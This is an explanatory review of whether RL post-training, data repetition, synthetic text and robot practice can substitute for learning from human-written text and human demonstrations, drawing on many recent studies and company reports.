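Nobody can be sure what was in the trillions of tokens used to pretrain an ordinary language model. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented grammar, which lets the model replace certain strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers could check every step the model wrote against the rules.

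The model then had to reduce long strings to one letter, using at most 256 tokens per solution. The researchers chose many strings too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit. Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had started to skip steps, going from "bae" directly to "a", and it reused these shortcuts in later problems.

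Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well than RL. Imitation copies a whole solution, including any invalid steps that didn't prevent success. RL also compares successes with failures. If an invalid step appears in two of eight successes and six of eight failures, imitation still trains the model to repeat it, while RL makes it less likely.

This is good evidence that RL can create procedures that were not in a model's pretraining data. But these procedures are compressed versions of ones the model had already learned, and the token limit forced the compression. With a longer limit, the original model might have solved many of the same problems slowly. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model could find, within 16 attempts, valid short solutions that it had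 rarely found in 1,024 attempts before.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining and RL separately. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems that needed between two and ten operations, then applied RL on problems of various lengths. A solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

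On problems with up to ten operations, RL improved the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem but not when it had 128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally, its score with 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. It also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any it had practised. RL therefore extended what the model could solve when the practice problems were slightly too hard for it, and mainly made it more reliable when they were easy.

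These findings make the two sides of the dispute largely compatible. Yue and colleagues tested models on competition mathematics and programming, which people have written about at length, so RL had little to add at large k. It had more to add on the invented tasks, provided pretraining had brought success within reach.

A developer could in principle keep giving a model harder problems as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for such a sequence, because otherwise the model can't learn anything from the problems that most require new reasoning. Nobody has shown how much a language model can improve this way. The controlled experiments used small models and artificial tasks, where developers can produce problems of any difficulty, but in real research somebody has to find the intermediate problems.

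### Does practice in one field help in others?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a skill carries over between settings. They set the same arithmetic problems in different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One kind of story was common in the pretraining data and the other was rare, but RL used both equally. When the rarer kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to extend the skill to it. At 1%, RL worked well and raised the score at 128 attempts by up to 60%.

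*OMEGA* (2025) tested how well RL training transfers between mathematics problems. RL consistently raised accuracy on the types of problem a model had practised, often to above 69% on individual skills. Models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

R1's development gives some evidence about whether gains from RL transfer outside mathematics. The RL stage on checkable questions raised its AIME score by 15 points and its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, by about 10. On ordinary requests, one measure of helpfulness rose by about six points and another fell by about four. Both rose sharply only when DeepSeek added general examples and preference rewards. This fits Ord's hypothesis that RL trades breadth for depth, although the extra reasoning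 helped with exams.

### Results beyond the human record

A mathematician with an open problem needs only one correct proof. If a program can check each attempt, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts may still be useful, and RL that raises the rate to one in a thousand cuts the average number of attempts needed by a factor of a thousand. The mathematician would have little reason to care whether RL created the ability or only made it less rare.

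AlphaProof's results are the most reliably checked, since Lean verified the proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry solved one. AlphaProof's three included the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and practised on them, gradually working towards the originals. This took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in all.

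AlphaProof built on human mathematics and found these proofs through its own search. They went beyond the proofs it had learned from, but the people who set the problems already had solutions.

Open problems are a stricter test, because a model has to find arguments that nobody has recorded. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set uses some of the hundreds of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, choosing ones that remain unsolved. In a run with a fixed budget, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68. People had posed the questions and developed most of the techniques a solver would use. The result suggests that such systems can go beyond what people have written, but rarely on problems that somebody else has chosen. It can't show how much RL contributed, because models of this kind learn from both text and their own attempts.

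People can also easily mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that he had listed them as open only because he didn't know of the papers that solved them. GPT-5 had found those papers, which was useful, but it was an example of learning from people.

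OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

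A Lean proof leaves very little doubt that the formal statement is true. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. By 7 October they had had one day to check the results, so those without Lean proofs rested mainly on OpenAI's word. Here too, people supplied the concepts and the famous conjectures. If the proofs hold up, the model found the arguments through search, on a scale that no individual mathematician could match.

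It is harder to say what AI contributed to a finding in biology. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude got an important part of the discovery from people using it, rather than from its training. To determine what Claude added, someone would need to compare the group's earlier results and messages with Claude's later proposals, and check which proposals experiments had confirmed.

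## Is human text running out, and can computation replace it?

RL improved language models most when pretraining had already given them some chance of success, so developers still need good human text even if most of their new computation goes into RL. Each generation of models has tended to be trained on more text than the last, but people write new text far more slowly than developers add chips.

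### How much text is left?

The best-known estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. They revised this in 2024, and Epoch AI summarises the new figures in a piece also titled *Will we run out of data?*. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% chance that the total is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. Its median estimate for when a single training run would use all of this text is 2028, with an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032.

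Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion. They assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of this, because so much of the web is repetitive or badly written. They also assume that training on that portion several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text.

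The 300 trillion tokens are therefore not all different. Under the same assumptions, only about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text are distinct. The date moved from 2024 to 2028 mainly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once, not because anyone had discovered a large new supply.

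Few leading companies disclose how much text they train their models on. DeepSeek trained the two versions of its V4 model on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Qwen3's developers reported 36 trillion in 2025, and K2-Horizon's largest figure is 22 trillion. Some of these tokens are synthetic, so the totals overstate how much human text went into training.

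These sizes have grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, datasets would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by 2026, but DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion. If datasets grew from that size at the historical rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years. At the slower rate from Llama 3 to V4, they would take between five and six years. The largest American laboratories may use much larger datasets, but they haven't published the sizes.

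Developers could look beyond the public web to closed social platforms and messaging apps, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would violate people's privacy on a huge scale and delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Commissioning new text wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Laboratories do pay experts to write, but in far smaller amounts, to train models in particular skills.

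### Why larger models need more text

The Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, predicts a model's average penalty per token from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D it trains on:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

No model can remove the 1.69, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The other two terms are penalties for too small a model and too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and the usual rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight.

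Suppose a developer has trained a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens and can now afford 100 times as much computation.

| Plan | Weights | Tokens | Removable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.22 |
| Ten times the weights and ten times the text | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.11 |
| A hundred times the weights and the same text | 10 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.16 |

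If the developer finds ten times as much text, the removable penalty halves. Without that text, the penalty falls by only about a quarter. Even an infinitely large model could not get it below 0.15, because the shortage of text accounts for that much.

If a developer trains on 20 tokens per weight, the text it needs grows with the square root of computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold a year and web text by 3%. At those rates, the need for text doubles every year while the supply hardly changes. Epoch AI calculates that after the text runs out, making models larger could still bring gains equivalent to using about 100 times more computation with model size and text growing together. Progress from this source would then level off.

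### Reading the same text again

Repeating existing text is the simplest substitute for new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less. A model that has seen a passage many times starts to memorise its exact wording, which doesn't help it predict anything else.

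The four-pass rule may not hold for the largest models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) measured how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one in training models with 14 million to 600 million weights. Repeated tokens were worth less in larger models and when there was more text per weight. The paper's fitted formula implies that, with 20 tokens per weight, endless repetition makes a text worth at most five times its length in new text to a model with 600 million weights, and about two and a half times to a model with 7 billion.

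For a model with a trillion weights, the same formula gives a multiplier of only 1.2. This figure deserves little trust, because it is extrapolated to a model more than 1,000 times larger than any in the experiment. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) similarly reports that the harm from repeating data rose faster than the number of passes, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. If this continues at the scale of the leading models, Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens is too high, because it is based on repetition multiplying the stock by at least three.

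### Better ways to repeat

Better training methods can get more out of each pass. Researchers express the gain as a multiple of data. A method with a multiple of two does as well with 100 million tokens as the baseline does with 200 million. The table includes results from Kim and colleagues, their follow-up study *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

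| Method | Multiple of data | Extrapolated limit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger weight decay, one model | 2.09 | 2.29 | Repeated passes with ordinary settings |
| Strong weight decay, five models averaged | 3.75 | 5.17 | Repeated passes with ordinary settings |
| Extra training on text with hidden words | About 1.3 | – | Strong weight decay alone |
| 32 rewritten versions of each document | 1.48 | – | Strong weight decay alone |
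| 32 rewritten versions joined into one long document | 1.64 | – | Strong weight decay alone |
| 32 passages of reasoning inserted in each document | 1.80 | – | Strong weight decay alone |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it, so the model retains patterns that recur in many documents better than the quirks of a single one. In their 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues trained each model on 200 million tokens, about as much text as 1,600 novels. Under ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it memorised more. With weight decay at about 30 times the usual strength, larger models consistently did better.

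Kim and colleagues improved results further by averaging the predictions of several models trained on the same text, each starting from different random weights and seeing the documents in a different order. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than the limit the researchers had predicted for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns different useful clues from the same text, while a single model tends to learn only a few that are good enough.

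Running several models for every answer takes a lot of computation, but distillation avoids most of it. The researchers had eight models write text, then trained one new model with 300 million weights on a mixture of that text and the original documents. The new model kept 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the eight models' combined weights. The researchers got a smaller gain when a single model of the same size as the new one wrote the text. The new model had no human text that the first one lacked, so the gain came from using computation to extract more from the same documents.

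Kim and colleagues report their largest gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, in mathematics. They further trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens from the OctoThinker project's collection of mathematical text. Eight such models averaged together scored 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens. However, the model trained on the full collection used the project's original settings. Updating the weights after smaller batches of text alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings might also have improved the model trained on all the text, so the true gain is probably smaller.

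Diffusion language models seemed to offer a different solution. A diffusion model fills in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, so each pass over a document gives it a different task. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that these models kept learning from repeated text long after next-token models had stopped.

Xu and colleagues show that the comparison depended heavily on weight decay. They trained models with 257 million weights on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a penalty of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, these fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are about level, and most of the diffusion model's advantage had come from using too little weight decay in the ordinary model. Hiding words still helped a little, since adding text with hidden words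 to the ordinary models' training gave the same benefit as having about 1.3 times as much text.

Nobody knows whether these gains will carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the savings would persist with more tokens. But DeepSeek used 20,000 times as much text, and the results of Qin and colleagues suggest that savings shrink with scale. Qin and colleagues tried weight decay up to 16 times the usual strength, so ordinary settings alone don't explain their result.

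If the most optimistic multiple, 5.17, held at any scale and the need for text doubled every year, the saving in text would last about two years and four months. Computation can therefore postpone the shortage, but on present evidence a single improvement of this size can't remove it.

### Can models write the missing text?

Models can also produce new training text, and the safest way is to start from something a person wrote. In a 2026 study, Kim and colleagues had a Llama model with 8 billion weights rewrite each web document as an encyclopedia article up to 32 times. A smaller model trained on the originals and the rewrites predicted ordinary web text better, even though the rewrites didn't read like web text. After about 32 versions, more rewriting seemed to add little.

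Two changes made the synthetic text more useful. First, the researchers joined all the versions of a document and put the original last. This may work because the original usually contains details that the rewritten versions leave out, so the model has to learn to fill them in. Second, they cut a document into pieces and had the Llama model explain how each piece leads to the next. The gain from these long documents kept growing as they added more synthetic text.

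Meta had trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the small model's 200 million, so some of the gain may have come from human text that reached the small model through the rewriting. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. For example, more capable student models benefited more. But they did not train a rewriter on the 200 million tokens alone, because it would have been too weak to do the job. Their multiples therefore don't show what a developer could gain after using all available text, when no model trained on more text would exist.

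Rewriting may also help large models less. Qin and colleagues found that rewriting text worked better than repeating it only for small models trained on little text. They predict that rewriting becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion weights or more, or with at least four times the usual amount of text per weight. Yet K2-Horizon's developers used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding, because Qin and colleagues used a rewriter with only 1.7 billion weights and measured how well models predict web text. Worked solutions and planning exercises can teach useful skills that are rare on the web.

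Training on text that models write from scratch is riskier. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation made more mistakes, a decline the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

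Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If the next model trains only on those documents, it won't learn that the disease exists, and neither will later models trained the same way. Small errors also build up over generations, much as copying errors did in the simulations of human culture.

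Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version in which each generation of models kept 10% of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that collapse comes from throwing old data away. In their experiments, each generation trained on the original human data plus everything earlier models had written, and performance didn't collapse.

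They also worked out the effect for linear regression, a simple statistical method. If each generation replaces the data, the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large in the tenth as in the first. If the data accumulate, the error in generation n is the first generation's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

That is about 1.55 in the tenth generation and never more than 1.65. The human data stay in the mixture, and each new batch of synthetic text is a smaller part of the whole.

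Accumulation prevents collapse, but it doesn't mean synthetic text can fully replace human text. The error in this formula still rises slightly, whereas developers want it to fall. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) also showed mathematically that even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, systematic errors in it can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. A developer can avoid this by checking or selecting the text, as DeepSeek did when it kept only R1's better solutions. Doing so is much easier in mathematics than in history or medical advice.

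Developers also have to deal with synthetic text that others have already published on the web. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens that includes web pages, code, scientific papers and technical reports. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered out web pages containing mass-produced, automatically generated text. Older human text becomes more valuable as such pages become more common.

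### Children learn from far fewer words

Children show that a learner can master a language with very little data. They hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is more than 250,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

Language models need far more text than children do partly because they learn far more facts. But adults can also develop expertise with relatively little text. Someone reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 270 million words in 50 years. That can be enough to become an excellent lawyer or historian, though not an expert in every subject.

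Children also have advantages that a word count doesn't measure. They see and touch the things people talk about, ask questions, and are born with brains that evolution has shaped for learning. Sight alone can't explain the gap, because blind children learn to speak too.

Children may also use more computation per word. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. Over 13 years, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations for each word a child hears. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 7.5 × 10¹¹ per word in training, roughly 1/5,000 as many. The brain estimate is very uncertain, and much of the brain's activity goes into seeing and moving. But the comparison is consistent with the experiments on limited text, where more computation partly made up for less data.

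Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. The best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words, but the tests covered mainly grammar and basic comprehension. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won in 2024 with a model trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden words, an approach Xu and colleagues later used. Teams could also train on captioned pictures, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' own models.

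The 2024 organisers found that an entry's score was strongly related to how much computation its team had used, even though every team had the same limit on words. In 2025 they allowed at most ten passes over the text, partly because children don't hear everything from their childhood repeated hundreds of times. The earlier results therefore show how much more a model can learn from a small text with extra computation, but not that the models learned as efficiently as children.

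If developers closed even part of the gap in learning efficiency between models and children, both learning from people and scaling up computation would become more effective. Models would use more computation to learn more from the same text, but the knowledge would still come from what people had written. The benefit could be largest where text has always been scarce, such as for a rare disease with 50 published papers or a language with a few thousand speakers. A model that needs fewer examples might also need fewer of its own attempts during RL. Developers would take longer to run out of human text, though AI might still depend on it just as much.

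### Asking people better questions

A child can ask about whatever confuses it, but most language models train on whatever text or labels they receive. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested letting the learner choose which questions to ask in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Asghari and colleagues compared their method with an older one, in which a fixed language model writes pairs of answers, a reward model learns from people's choices between them, and the language model improves only afterwards. As it improves, its answers differ more and more from the ones people compared. The new method instead updates both models after every 64 choices, so people always compare the kind of answers the language model currently gives. Earlier attempts at this tended to deteriorate suddenly during training, which Asghari and colleagues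 prevented by adding a small positive amount to every reward signal.

The researchers also chose more informative pairs. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which answer people would prefer, and the program showed people the pair on which the predictions varied most. For example, a choice between "Positive" and "Neutral" shows which networks predicted people's preferences better, while a choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" reveals almost nothing about what people want.

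With a Gemma model of 9 billion weights, the new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the older method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with the older one. They base this prediction on extending two fitted curves far beyond the data, since a billion choices is 5,000 times the 200,000 training prompts in the experiment.

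The experiment also replaced live raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. This model both simulated the raters' choices and judged the final answers. The tenfold saving therefore shows how quickly one model can learn another's approximation of human preferences. Real raters get tired, disagree with one another and notice things the model misses. A trial with people could show how much of the saving remains.

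## Do robots and computer-using agents learn more from watching people or from practice?

Writing conveys physical skills badly. A recipe may include the step "crack an egg into a bowl", but not how hard to hit the shell or what to do with the thumbs. To learn this from people, a robot has to learn from their behaviour, and usable behavioural data is much scarcer on the web than text. Robot developers therefore have to collect most of that data themselves or let the robot practise.

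### Four ways to teach a robot

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while software records the robot's camera footage and arm movements. Developers can also film people doing the work with their own hands. Both methods use the social channel, since the robot learns from people. Through the compute channel, a robot can learn from practice, either in simulation, where a program calculates the physics, or on real objects.

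| Source of skill | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot, a control rig and a trained operator for every hour of data | Slow to collect, and limited by the operator's speed and skill |
| Video of people | A camera, plus computation to estimate how the hands moved | Human hands differ from robot hands, and video doesn't record force |
| Simulation | Computation, and the work of modelling each object | Real objects behave differently |
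| The robot's own trials | Robot time, repairs, and people to supervise | Slow, and the robot must already succeed sometimes |

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares the supply of robot demonstrations, which people record by controlling a robot remotely (teleoperation), with the supply of first-person video. A low-cost teleoperation station costs about $20,000. Fifty people took 12 months to collect the 350 hours of demonstrations in DROID, a well-known dataset, and the most generous count of all public robot data is around 20,000 hours. By contrast, a single video collection, HumanNet, has over 800,000 hours of first-person footage. Another, Egocentric-100K, has about 100,000 hours from cameras that 14,228 factory workers wore on their heads, or roughly seven hours each.

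Robots that only imitate people also suffer from compounding errors, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence explains in *π*0.6* (2025), an account of one of its models. When a robot makes a small mistake, such as gripping a cup slightly off-centre, it ends up in a situation a little different from any in its demonstrations, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the errors of a system that learns by imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a robot gets one move in 10,000 wrong while things look familiar, but gets every move wrong after its first mistake. It will make half a wrong move on average over 100 moves and about 48 over 1,000, so a task ten times as long produces nearly a hundred times as many errors. Demonstrations by skilled operators don't help much, because skilled operators rarely get into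 the situations the robot needs to recover from. The robot has to act and make its own mistakes, and then either discover how to fix them or have someone show it.

### Why robots learn to walk in simulation

A simulated robot can practise around the clock without breaking anything, and this works very well for learning to walk. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single GPU. The robots took under four minutes to learn to cross flat ground and about 20 to learn to cross uneven ground, and the skill transferred to a real robot.

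A simulated skill can fail on real hardware because RL adapts to the simulator's physics, including its errors. If the simulator makes rubber slightly too sticky, the robot will learn a grip that is slightly too loose. Developers guard against this by varying friction, weight and motor strength from one simulated trial to the next, so the robot has to learn movements that work across the whole range.

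That is easier for walking than for handling objects. A walking robot always has the same body, mostly touches only the ground, and can correct a badly placed foot with the next step. Its reward is also simple, because it only has to move in the right direction without falling. A robot that handles objects needs a good model of every object it touches, and cloth, cardboard and liquids are all hard to model. It also has less room for error. If a screwdriver's tip is 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, tilting the grip by one degree moves the tip by 1.7 millimetres, which is enough to miss a small screw.

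OpenAI's 2019 attempt to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube shows how much harder this is. The hand practised for the equivalent of 13,000 years in simulation. On the real cube, it finished the most difficult scrambles only 20% of the time, even though a conventional program had worked out which faces to turn.

Simulation of objects has improved since then. Humanoid, a company that builds robots for factories and warehouses, reports in *KinetIQ Ascend* that its robots now routinely reach 100% success in simulated copies of their workplaces. But it still runs its final training on real robots, because it finds accurate models of grippers, objects and the contact between them too hard to produce for many different workplaces. Some robots combine learning from people with practice. In one experiment described below, a humanoid robot learned to use its hands from recordings of people,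 while separately trained software kept it balanced.

### What robots learn from watching hands

Training a robot on video of a person requires a record of the person's movements. Software estimates the position of each joint in the person's hand, then converts the hand's pose into the nearest one a robot hand could take. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *EgoScale* for 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, workshops and factories. They trained a model to predict the hand movements, then gave it robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except rolling up a shirt, which had 20.

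The score for completing these tasks rose from 0.30 for a model trained on 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 for one trained on 20,000. The score gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. The error in predicting human movements also fell steadily, closely following the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

The paper defines D as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the video lowers the predicted error by about 0.002. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the predicted error would reach zero at around 3 million hours.

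The model still needed robot data, but only a little. The researchers added a training stage with 50 hours of data from people and four hours from robots, both doing similar tasks at similar tables. The model then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. Models trained without the large video collection, or without the extra stage, failed.

Ma and colleagues made the fairest comparison between human video and teleoperation. They pretrained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. They then trained both copies on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks, and measured how far each model's predicted movements were from the correct ones on those tasks and on 25 others.

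| Pretraining | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No hand or robot data | About 0.0103 | About 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Human video and robot data gave nearly equal results on practised tasks, but human video gave about 20% less error on new ones. Adding more robot data hardly helped with new tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to variety, since robots in laboratories repeat a limited set of tasks in the same few rooms. People also work faster, so 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate sequences of movement, while 100 hours of robot data contained only about 8,000. The comparison therefore gave human video more than five times as many examples, although a developer paying by the hour would count that as an advantage.

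In Ma and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the alternative. The alternative had not been pretrained on robot data, though the abstract can give the impression that it had. The paper doesn't report a real-robot test comparing pretraining on human video with pretraining on robot data.

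Video also teaches some parts of a movement better than others. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from about 18 hours to 1,850. The error in predicting where a real robot's wrist would go fell by about a fifth, but the errors for turning the wrist and positioning the fingers showed no consistent decline. Success in a simulated kitchen rose by five or six percentage points, which could be partly luck with 240 attempts per model. The researchers suggest that the finer movements don't carry over because human and robot hands differ too much and software estimates finger positions too poorly.

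Zheng and colleagues had more success with pretraining on finger movements. Without it, their robot did badly and often gripped tools too weakly. They used over ten times as much video and a robot hand with 22 movable joints, so finger skills may need more data and a more human-like hand. The variety of the data mattered in both studies. In EgoStudy, pretraining on a single collection of videos led to at least 2.8 times as much wrist error as pretraining on a mixture of about the same size. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also treats increasing variety as separate from increasing hours.

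### Companies with hundreds of thousands of hours

The largest experiments come from companies, which reported the results in this part themselves. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, with 10,000 hours being added each week. More pretraining data improved performance on all 16 sets of tasks the company tested. But models with 1 billion weights soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. The network's capacity therefore limited how much it could learn from recordings of people.

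The best results still required a lot of training on the particular tasks. Generalist compared models trained on 5.6 hours of task data with models trained on over 550 hours, and the larger amount produced the highest success rates, up to 99%. According to Generalist's *GEN-1* (April 2026), its next model needed only about one hour of robot data for each task, after pretraining on half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore as they worked. The company pretrained the earlier model on the same kind of recordings, and neither model's pretraining included robot data.

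| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns provide the best evidence here for learning from people, because the models share a design and only one had pretraining. Average success was 19% without pretraining and 64% with it. The rise from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist also used more computation, improved its training methods and added RL, so the extra recordings account for only part of it. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried.

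Dyna Robotics has gone further, with over a million hours of first-person video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, lists the company's results on 14 tasks after some training on robots. The overall score was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% until the video reached a million hours, when it jumped to 90%. But the last 900,000 hours raised the overall score by only eight points. If another tenfold increase brought the same gain, 10 million hours would still leave the score at about 61%.

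### Practice on real robots

Factories need a success rate well above 61%. Humanoid aims for 99.9%, because a robot on a production line may repeat a task thousands of times a day. At 3,000 repetitions a day, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time still fails 30 times.

Physical Intelligence's Recap method combines demonstrations, corrections and practice. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. After further demonstrations of one task, the robot attempts it repeatedly. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.

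As in RL for language models, one label at the end of a ten-minute attempt contains very little information, and it doesn't show where the robot went wrong. A robot making espresso may fail to fit the coffee holder into the machine because it picked the holder up at a bad angle much earlier. Recap therefore trains another network to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 300 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The robot got 100 steps closer in 50, so those actions were 50 steps better than expected. If the later prediction is 290, the actions were 40 steps worse than expected. Recap uses these differences to mark actions as good or bad and trains the robot on all of them with the marks attached. When the robot is deployed, it is instructed to take good actions.

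The table gives results from Physical Intelligence and Humanoid. All are the companies' own measurements, and none comes with an independent test.

| Task | Company | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | Rose to over 90% | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Physical Intelligence | Rose to about 90% for folding and labelling | Twice as many successes per hour |
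| Handing over items from a cluttered tote | Humanoid | 80% to 98% | 85% higher throughput |
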